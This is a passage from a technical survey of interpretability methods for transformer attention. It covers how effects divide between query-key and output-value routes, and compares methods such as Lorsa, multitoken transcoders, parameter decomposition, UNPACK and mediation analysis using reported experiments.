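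Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. The head's attention to "a" fell to 0.08 with Zambia and 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. The median attention with the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head avoids places that belong together, though the drop from 0.87 to 0.27 suggests that something else about "Ivory Coast" also raised the head's attention.

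They also wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The vectors for countries and their cities were somewhat similar in the residual stream (average cosine similarity +0.17), but the head's query for a country had a similarity of −0.47 with its keys for that country's cities and close to zero with its keys for cities elsewhere. Similarity in the residual stream can therefore be a poor guide to whether a head will connect two features. These experiments measured attention but not the model's predictions, and the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text.

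Attributions for individual examples can also suggest too broad a rule. An early-layer head attended between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other digits, and this pairing seemed to cover all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

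### Keys, queries and values compared

These cases show that some features act through keys or queries, but not how large those routes are compared with the OV route. Zou and colleagues measured this for directions they added to the residual stream. Their prompts each contained ten labelled words. They added a concept vector at one word, and the model had to report which word they had changed or answer that none had changed.

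They studied 32 middle-layer heads in each of three models, which they had chosen because the heads' outputs influenced whether the model reported a change. The added vector changes each head's score for a position by

Δs = (Δk · q′ + k · Δq) / √d,

where k is the original key, q′ is the new query and d is the head's dimension. One term comes from the change in the key and the other from the change in the query. The change in the head's output splits in the same way, into changed values with the new attention weights and changed attention weights with the old values. The researchers removed each part separately and counted how often the model still named the right word. The percentages are for 100 concepts that the models located relatively well.

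| Part removed from the 32 heads | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Change in queries | 43.6% | 67.3% | 83.1% |
| Change in keys | 32.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% |
| Change in attention, with old values | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Change in values, with new attention | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |

In all three models, the change in keys mattered more than the change in queries, and the change in values mattered most. But the value part includes the interaction between new values and new attention, so it is not a pure OV effect. This probably explains why removing the change in keys did more harm than removing the whole attention part. Without the change in keys, the heads attend less to the positions whose values have changed, and this loss belongs to the value part.

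Attention was more decisive in one or two heads in a later layer of each model. Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the token after a different labelled word. Qwen then named that word in 63% of trials, LLaMA in 70% and Gemma in 36%. They named the changed word in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively. Without this intervention, the heads increased their attention to the token after the changed word, not to the word itself. Any trace of the added vector at that token must have arrived through an earlier head, just as information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally".

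## Alternative units for attention: sparse heads, subspaces and parameters, 2024 to 2026

QK attributions and head loadings both treat the attention head as the basic unit, which works well if each head has one function. But a model may spread one function over several heads and give one head parts of several functions, a possibility known as attention superposition. Dividing an effect by head would then split one mechanism and mix its parts with parts of others. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tried other units: large sets of simpler heads, subspaces of the queries and keys, and pieces of the weight matrices.

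### Attention superposition

In January 2024, Anthropic showed that attention superposition can occur in a toy model. The researchers generated five attention functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. Each head used a weighted mixture of the five patterns and mixed the five OV matrices with the same weights.

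If m_f is the pair of weights that function f has in the two heads, the heads' combined output is

Σ (m_f · m_g) · A_f ⊗ O_g, summed over all pairs f, g,

where A_f is one function's attention pattern and O_g is another's OV matrix. The terms with f = g are the intended functions. The others are interference, in which the heads attend according to one function but copy what another should copy. For instance, if the five weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Interference this strong does little harm only if the unwanted terms rarely find anything to copy. This fits Anthropic's finding that superposition appeared with sparse OV matrices but usually not with dense ones.

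*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same thing happens in language models. It cites "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also copy tokens and complete acronyms, and a survey of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of the heads could not be interpreted. The paper warns that a single head's QK circuit can mislead an analyst in such cases, because the circuit may reflect the head's other functions and only part of the one under study.

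### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, in which each head would have a single function. To keep the heads simple, they used the penalty

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1,

where ‖·‖ here is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. An example with β = 0.75 shows the purpose of this range. Two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with QK and OV matrices of norm 1, have a total penalty of 2 in separate heads but (2 × 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8 in one head, so the penalty favours separating them. An induction head that can match 10 properties and copy 10 others has a penalty of (10 × 10)^0.75 ≈ 32. Splitting it into 100 heads, one for each combination, would raise this to 100, so the penalty favours keeping it whole.

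Some heads in the wide layer did implement particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction. But the results were messy and the layer was difficult to train, so Jermyn and colleagues turned to multitoken transcoders, which reuse the original model's attention patterns. Each feature in a multitoken transcoder has an activation a(j) at every source position, calculated much as in a sparse autoencoder. It also has a fixed weight λʰ for each head in the layer and a write direction d. Its output at position i is

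d · Σ P(i, j) a(j), summed over j, with P(i, j) = Σ λʰ Aʰ(i, j), summed over heads h.

These weights are the same on every prompt, unlike the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues. They can also be negative, and a common kind of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

Jermyn and colleagues trained a multitoken transcoder with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When they limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. More of its features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

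Functions may also span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with comparable error.

With the attention patterns taken as given, a multitoken transcoder can show a feature's OV effect but not its QK effect.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues trained a complete substitute for the attention layer, with its own queries and keys, which they call Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head reads one direction, w_v, and writes one direction, w_o. Its activation at position i is

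z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · (w_v · x(j)), summed over j,

and it writes z(i) · w_o to the residual stream. Only the heads with the largest activations contribute at each position.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

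The last row reflects a compromise between reconstruction quality and parameter count. Reducing the dimension of the QK circuits made the reconstruction much worse, so He and colleagues kept the original dimension and limited the number of parameters by having each group of 64 heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share one QK circuit. Heads in the same group therefore attend to the same positions and differ only in what they read and write.

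One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its value direction reads features for "you" and "your", and its output promotes "you" as the next token. Its attention depends mainly on a query feature for the current token, such as "thank", and key features showing that a token is "you" and follows "thank". An early feature for "you" therefore supplies the content that the head copies, while information about the preceding token helps determine where the head attends. In the original model, heads 5.0 and 5.7 shared this function almost equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads captured functions spread over several original heads.

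Lorsa can also break a calculation into small steps. For "36+62=", three heads in the Llama substitute retrieved the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three heads did the same for 62.

He and colleagues compared Lorsa with sparse autoencoders of the same size, using a language model to rate how understandable each unit was. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Most Lorsa heads were never active, and early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between heads failed. Lorsa's QK circuits were not simply copies of the original model's, so they explain why Lorsa attends where it does, which may differ from the original model's reason even when the outputs match. He, Wang and colleagues (2026)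 add in the conference version of the paper that replacing all the components of a toy transformer with sparse ones revealed clear circuits.

The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release for that model to April 2026. Attribution graphs from these models have two kinds of node, transcoder features and Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa node, Neuronpedia lists the features that contributed most to its attention. Neuronpedia has published an example graph for the Dallas and Austin prompt.

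Adding attention nodes changes which effects count as direct. Information that moves between positions now passes through a Lorsa node, so its effect is indirect, whereas the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues count it as direct. An edge between two transcoder features then represents only the effect carried by the residual stream, apart from any contribution through error terms. The graph can show both the OV and QK routes, but each explanation depends on how closely the transcoders and Lorsa modules match the original model.

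### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Other methods keep the original heads and look for simpler parts inside their QK circuits. An attention score depends on pairs of features, so explaining it requires knowing which query features interact with which key features.

Bilinear sparse dictionaries, introduced in 2024, describe attention as interactions between query features and key features. First, two sparse networks learn to produce queries and keys that reproduce the model's attention patterns. They can ignore differences between very low scores, because the softmax turns these scores into weights near zero. Then a learned mask removes as many pairs of query and key features as possible while preserving the patterns. In GPT-2 small, 2,400 query features, 2,400 key features and 12 heads gave about 69 million possible interactions per layer. Between 25,000 and 51,000 were enough to reproduce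 the patterns well in the three layers tested. But 80% to 95% of the features were never active, and many of the others were hard to interpret.

On prompts about Mary and John, heads 10.0 and 10.7 had the same most active query-key pair, which made them attend to names. But head 10.0 is a name mover and head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so they have opposite effects on the logit. A dictionary of queries and keys can explain why both heads attend to "Mary", but not why their effects are opposite, because that difference is in their OV circuits.

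Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version in which each query feature could interact with only one key feature. It relied almost entirely on about 1,000 induction features, including some for surnames and for syllables in words starting with C or K. But with a reasonably small number of active features, the method did not match the original attention patterns well. The researchers suspected that single directions might be too simple and moved on to features with several dimensions.

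### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Singular value decomposition avoids training a dictionary. It writes a head's QK matrix as a sum of pairs of directions, so that the attention score becomes

s(i, j) = Σ σₖ · (uₖ · x(i)) · (vₖ · x(j)), summed over k,

where uₖ is a query-side direction, vₖ is a key-side direction and σₖ is the strength of their interaction. The number of terms is at most the head's dimension, and each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction. Several studies had found that these directions often matched features that a head used, but the reason was unclear.

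Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model that learned its features and a head's QK matrix together. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend when one feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 feature pairs, and all the relevant features again matched singular vectors.

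The researchers proved that when one pair of features determines the scores, the trained QK matrix has a single pair of singular vectors,

u ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ x and v ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹ y,

where x and y are the two features, and the columns of X and Y are all the features that can appear on the query side and key side. If features are spread equally in all directions, u and v match x and y exactly. Otherwise, they tilt away from features that would interfere. Suppose the query side has only two features, x = (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives u ∝ (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with x and is at right angles to the other feature. It is therefore a good direction for detecting x, but not the direction in which an earlier component wrote x.

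Singular vectors are orthogonal, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly orthogonal too. In the toy model, the important features became nearly orthogonal during training. The 20 pairs also had different target strengths, which helps because singular vectors with equal singular values are not unique. Neither condition has to hold in a language model, where the true features are unknown.

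Franco and colleagues therefore tested their explanation indirectly. If features match singular vectors, a few terms in the sum should account for most of a head's score when it attends strongly. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia. The result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish that each direction represents a recognisable concept.

### Contrastive covariance

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a property in advance, such as a word's category, and compare keys that match the query in this property with keys that do not.

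Suppose a query and a key each contain two independent properties, z₁ and z₂:

q = B₁z₁ + B₂z₂

k = A₁z₁′ + A₂z₂′

The matrices B and A show how the head represents the properties in its queries and keys. To isolate the first property, Lee and colleagues use two keys for each query. In one, z₁′ equals z₁, and in the other it differs, while z₂′ is the same in both. They average the product q kᵀ over many examples of each kind. If the properties have an average of zero, the cross terms disappear:

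C⁺ = B₁ E[z₁z₁ᵀ] A₁ᵀ + B₂ E[z₂z₂′ᵀ] A₂ᵀ

C⁻ = B₁ E[z₁z₁′ᵀ] A₁ᵀ + B₂ E[z₂z₂′ᵀ] A₂ᵀ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything about z₂:

ΔC = B₁ (E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ

For example, if z₁ is either 1 or −1, the first average is 1, the second is −1, and ΔC = 2B₁A₁ᵀ, which has rank one. In general, the singular vectors of ΔC give the subspaces that represent the property in queries and in keys. The rank of ΔC gives the dimension of these subspaces, which Lee and colleagues estimate by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm.

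In toy models, the method recovered the right dimensions as long as the head had enough of them for both properties. When it had too few, the head stored the properties in overlapping dimensions and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that attend to the items in a list belonging to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up one dimension. Exchanging only these components between the keys of two words, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much of the attention from one word to the other. Exchanging the components in a random five-dimensional subspace had far less effect. But some of the attention stayed on the original word after the category components were exchanged, so the heads must also use information outside those five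 dimensions.

Another set of prompts placed objects in boxes, as in "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held a given object. At the box label, the heads used the object's position in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either component between two labels moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

The letter "Z" contains no information about jam, so earlier layers must have moved that information to the label. There it acts through the key, while the correct answer is the letter itself. This is K-composition, as in an induction head. The intervention changes only the keys, so it measures the effect on attention without changing what the head copies.

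Lee and colleagues also split the query into a part for position, a part for identity and a remainder, which splits the attention score in the same way. In one example, identity contributed more than position, but some of the score remained unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, each one's share of the score depends on which one the analyst removes first. The main limitation is that the analyst has to choose the properties in advance, so the method can test whether a head uses an object's identity but will not find a property that nobody thought to compare.

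### Sparse attention after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model itself so that fewer connections needed explaining. For each pair of positions in a head, they added a gate that is either 0 or 1, with

probability of 1 = sigmoid(q(i) · k(j)),

and multiplied the usual attention weight by it. They then fine-tuned the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss close to a chosen target.

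| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open attention connections | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the preference for the right answer. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, sparse GPT-2 used 9 heads where the original used 61.

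Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the attribution graph, a cluster of features for "large" had direct edges to the "small" logit. In the sparse model, five key-query pairs, each in a different head, carried 80% of the attribution along these edges. In the original model, it took more than forty heads to reach the same share.

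With only five pairs, Draye and colleagues could examine why each head attended to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly influenced the keys, and features for bracketed tokens influenced the queries. They consider this consistent with the findings of Kamath and colleagues. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features acted through the queries, so the two models seem to direct attention differently.

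Having fewer connections makes it practical to apply other methods to each one, but does not by itself separate the OV effect from the QK effect. A position with a closed gate can still matter, because its score enters the softmax and can change the attention weights of positions with open gates. Fine-tuning also changed the model's parameters, so the five pairs explain the fine-tuned model, which may have reached the same answer in a different way from the original.

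### Decomposing the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the original weights instead of training a substitute layer. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over subcomponents c

A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when the others are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. This makes it harder for the decomposition to contain two large subcomponents that merely cancel each other out.

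The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model used an average of 205 per token. Query, key, value and output matrices each have their own subcomponents, and most subcomponents of the query and key matrices extend over several heads. In a given head, a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′ contribute

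(v_c · x(i)) · (u_cᵀ R(j − i) u_c′) · (v_c′ · x(j))

to the attention score, where R is the rotation for the distance between positions and the u vectors are restricted to that head. The second attention layer had 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, so 720 pairs described its scores, apart from the remainder.

One pair of query and key subcomponents made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The QK part of this behaviour is therefore one mechanism spread over several heads. The heads' OV circuits read from largely different subspaces, so they probably copied different information from the same tokens. Calling one of these heads "the previous-token head" would describe only part of the behaviour.

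Another query subcomponent responded strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually mattered only if "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb. Two key subcomponents responded to those words, and without the words the query had nothing to match. So an early feature that activates such a query can have almost no effect on one prompt and a clear effect on another, at the same activation. The mechanism was also imprecise, and sometimes attended from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

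The decomposition is only partly faithful to the model. The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when the researchers randomly weakened unneeded subcomponents, and to about 2.94 when they kept only the needed ones. An adversarial search for harmful combinations changed the predictions moderately after 20 steps and completely disrupted them after 160, though Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness to such a search may not be desirable. It is unclear how well the method works on much larger models.

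### Which methods separate the OV and QK effects

| Method | Effect through what a head copies (OV) | Effect on where a head attends (QK) |
|---|---|---|
| Multitoken transcoders | Yes | No, patterns come from the original model |
| Lorsa and complete replacement models | Yes, in the substitute | Yes, in the substitute, with groups of heads sharing QK circuits |
| Bilinear dictionaries, singular vectors and contrastive covariance | No | Yes |
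| Sparse post-training | Only with another method | Only with another method |
| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Yes |

Even a method that covers both routes does not determine how to divide an effect between them. With Lorsa heads and parameter subcomponents, the output is still a product of attention weights and values, so the effect through the weights and the effect through the values overlap, as in the earlier example of one feature and one head.

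## Tests of 2026: attributed effects, ablation and interaction between routes

An effect calculated from a model's weights, or from one forward pass, is a prediction about what an intervention would do. For example, if an early feature's direction has a large dot product with a token's unembedding vector, removing the feature should lower that token's logit. Several papers from 2026 tested such predictions. Another, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the two standard ways of patching a component measure different effects, so interventions don't give a single value for the component's effect either.

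### Predictions from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng used only weights to predict what SAE features do in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied each feature's write direction by the unembedding matrix to get the feature's effect on every logit through the direct path. They also multiplied it by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer, and compared the feature's read direction with the token embeddings to see which input tokens should activate it.

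A feature counted as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma, about a quarter of features met this definition, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost no features in the first layers met it, but more than half in the last layers did. Llama's early features instead matched input tokens through their read directions.

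The two models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. An early Gemma feature that detects "cold" and writes in a direction close to the embedding of "cold" therefore also raises the logit of "cold". Llama has separate matrices, so the direction that embeds a token differs from the direction that raises its logit. A high direct-path score for an early Gemma feature may partly reflect the token the feature detects.

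Liu and Deng then removed semantic features one at a time, up to 100 in each of several layers, on the text that activated each feature most. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a write direction of similar length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of the token it should promote by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for removing the non-semantic feature. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

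At layer 5 of the larger Gemma model, the earliest layer in this test, the medians were 1.36 and 0.04. The direct-path score therefore identifies early features that affect the predicted token. But every later layer could respond to the removal, so 1.36 is a total effect, and the share that took the direct path is unknown. The tests on Llama began at layer 16, so they did not cover its early layers. The comparison also favours the semantic features, because the researchers chose text on which those features were as active as possible. The semantic features' writes were probably larger as a result, even with write directions of equal length.

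For attention, Liu and Deng simulated a softmax over all features in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys received more than 95% of its attention. They called a feature a key hub if it received, on average, more than 25% of the attention from the ten queries that attended to it most. In the larger Gemma model, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, so each softmax covers more keys, which may explain part of the difference.

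The average attention scores also varied with depth. In Gemma, they were positive in the middle layers and negative in the early and late ones. In Llama, they were negative in almost every layer and largest in magnitude in the middle layers. However, the softmax cancels the average of a query's scores over all keys, so we can learn little from these averages about where features direct attention.

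Ablation gives better evidence. For query specialists, Liu and Deng measured how much the head's attention pattern changed, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between probability distributions). For key hubs, they measured the change in average attention from later positions. They again compared each feature with a matched one.

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect, by layer | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.003 |
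| Median ratio to the matched feature's effect | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs in which the effect was larger | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

Query specialists had their largest median effects in the earliest layers tested, 0.246 at layer 5 of Gemma and 0.181 at layer 10 of Llama. No other layer's median exceeded 0.060. The effects of key hubs look tiny because each is an average over many later positions. In Llama's early layers, features that matched input tokens could also have higher attention scores than other features, so an early Llama feature that recognises a token seems to act more by steering attention than by the direct path. In Gemma, and in Llama's later layers, semantic features had lower attention scores than the rest.

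These scores cover only attention in the next layer. A feature can also persist in the residual stream and influence an attention head twenty layers later, as Liu and Deng acknowledge. They did not calculate effects through OV circuits or MLPs, so an early feature with low scores may still have a large effect on the output.

### Credit passed back through keys, queries and values

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces longer routes with a method called UNPACK, which needs one forward pass and no interventions, gradients or trained dictionary. UNPACK treats heads and MLPs as the same kind of lookup. A head's attention weights select values from different positions, while an MLP's activation function selects neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector.

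UNPACK starts with direct logit attribution, which gives every component some credit for the target logit, and works backwards:

1. It divides a component's credit among the positions or neurons that the component drew on, according to how much each contributed to the output.
2. For a head, it divides each position's share equally among the key, query and value branches.
3. Within each branch, it divides the credit among earlier components in proportion to what they contributed to the attention score or the value. For an MLP, it uses their contributions to each neuron's input.
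4. It repeats these steps until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

UNPACK can rank the earlier components that feed a head's queries, but it cannot measure whether the QK circuit mattered more than the OV circuit, because it assigns each branch a third of the credit by assumption.

Dividing in proportion also becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 10 and −9. Chen and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum divisor of 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 1.52 here. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59, so they no longer add up to 1. Without this minimum, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance.

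Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influenced later attention scores and later MLPs. To compare these scores with ablation, they removed one influence or the other in five Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and measured how much worse the predictions became. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

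The correlations are high, but the researchers tested only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. Components with more similar scores would be harder to rank. The test also used scores for single connections, before UNPACK had passed any credit back, so it doesn't validate the longer paths.

The better test of those paths is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For each group of heads, Chen and colleagues ranked the earlier heads that fed into it through each branch. The table gives the median rank of the best-ranked head from the upstream group found by path patching, excluding layer 0.

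| Connection found by path patching | Rank in the expected branch | Rank in other branches |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 1 | 10 (keys) |
| Duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 4 (keys), 13 (queries) |
| Previous token heads to induction heads' keys | 3 | 9 (values), 10 (queries) |

UNPACK thus recovered both the connections and the right branches from ordinary runs, without a second prompt for comparison.

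The attribution method differed from path patching in its treatment of layer 0. On control prompts with three different names, and so no repeated name to detect, it gave most of the known circuit little credit. Head 3.0's share of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and head 5.5's fell from 3.0% to about 0.3%. But layer-0 heads still received substantial credit. The share of head 0.1, which path patching had identified as a duplicate token head, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a bias term, which contributes to every prompt whatever the task.

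This need not be an error, because contribution and causal effect are different quantities. Suppose an early head adds 2.0 to an attention score on two prompts, while a later head adds 0.5 on the first prompt and nothing on the second. The early head contributed 80% of the first prompt's score of 2.5, but none of the difference between the prompts. UNPACK measures a head's contribution to the score, while patching measures its contribution to the difference.

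Separating the two required control prompts. For the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", Chen and colleagues had no matching prompts without the task, so they removed layer 0 from the ranking instead. The median ranks of the best components from the groups named in earlier research then rose from between 4 and 10 to between 2 and 3.5. Removing layer 0 helps to find the later circuit, but it discards the layer where early features originate.

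### Features near the cutoff

Attribution graphs between features can also fail because of how the autoencoder selects features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep the k features with the highest positive scores at each position and set the others to zero. A standard attribution graph assumes that an intervention leaves this selection unchanged.

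Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2, so the graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall by 0.2. Instead, the third feature replaces the second, whose activation drops from 3.0 to 0 while the third's rises from 0 to 2.9.

In five pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, Li found that removing one feature changed the next layer's selection 74% to 89% of the time. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score and selected the top k again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

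The linear estimates of the scores were therefore fairly accurate, and most of the error came from keeping the old selection. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found similar evidence by intervening on the source features of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of its graphs. In every graph, the target feature's input, before any threshold, changed in the predicted direction for at least 95% of these edges.

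Predicting the features better did not help predict the model's output. Li converted both sets of predicted activations back into residual-stream vectors and tested them on subject–verb agreement. The version that had reselected features did worse, because swapping whole features implied a larger change in the stream than the model had made. This test covers one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it suggests that some large effects between features arise from the dictionary's cutoff and have little counterpart in the model. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where activations shrink smoothly to zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, compared with 73% to 84% in the TopK pairs.

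### Pure effects and the interaction

Even with exact measurements, an effect may not divide cleanly between two routes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe what is left over with a decomposition from the statistics of mediation. As before, x₀ is the reference condition, x₁ is the condition of interest and Z is the mediator. Four runs of the model combine the two conditions with the two states of the mediator, and define three quantities:

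Pure indirect effect = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀)

Pure direct effect = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀)

Interaction = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) + Y(x₀)

When one adds the three lines, both mixed runs cancel and Y(x₁) − Y(x₀) remains, so

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

Denoising starts from x₀ and restores the mediator, so it measures the pure indirect effect. Noising starts from x₁ and corrupts the mediator, which gives

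Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) = pure indirect effect + interaction.

Noising therefore includes the whole interaction and denoising includes none of it.

In the earlier example of one feature and one head, the feature raised an attention weight from 0.5 to 0.8 through the QK route and the value at that position from 1 to 3 logits through the OV route. With the attention pattern as the mediator, the four runs give 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.4 logits.

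| Part of the feature's effect | Calculation | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect (QK) | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pure direct effect (OV) | 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Interaction | 2.4 − 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total effect | 2.4 − 0.5 | 1.9 |

Denoising the attention pattern would give a QK effect of 0.3, and noising it would give 0.9. The difference of 0.6 is the interaction, which the two earlier splits assigned to different routes.

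Authors use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention from VanderWeele that includes the interaction, and noising measures this version. The natural indirect effect through the attention pattern is 0.3 by one definition and 0.9 by the other.

The word "pure" can also mislead, because a pure effect depends on the starting point. If the analyst starts from the run with the feature and measures the effect of removing it, the pure QK effect is 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 and the pure OV effect is 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6. The interaction is still 0.6, the only one of the three terms that is the same in both directions, and the three add up to −1.9.

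### Weights and values in larger models

In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the same parts in four language models. Each model received rules, such as those for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that partly broke them, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. The researchers measured the model's preference for rule-following answers as a difference in log-probability. They then replaced the attention weights, the value vectors or both with those from a run whose retrieved text fitted the rules.

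All three interventions start from the same run, so the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate ones:

| Model | Both | Values only | Weights only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.367 | 0.934 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.175 | 1.472 | 0.265 | 0.438 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.322 | 0.857 | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.694 | 1.400 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Values accounted for most of the improvement, but in every model the interaction was larger than the effect of attention patterns alone. The share attributed to attention patterns therefore depends on whether the interaction is counted as part of their effect. In Llama 2, they account for 12% of the joint effect without the interaction and 35% with it. The effect of values also doesn't isolate the OV route from an early feature, because a value vector in a later layer contains whatever earlier attention has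 written at that position.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise found that patching what a head writes usually matched the full effect better than patching only its attention pattern. In one case, the match scores were 0.88 for what the head writes and 0.35 for the attention pattern. But for one order of the evidence in the prompt, both patches had substantial effects, so the balance between the routes can change with the prompt even within the same task.

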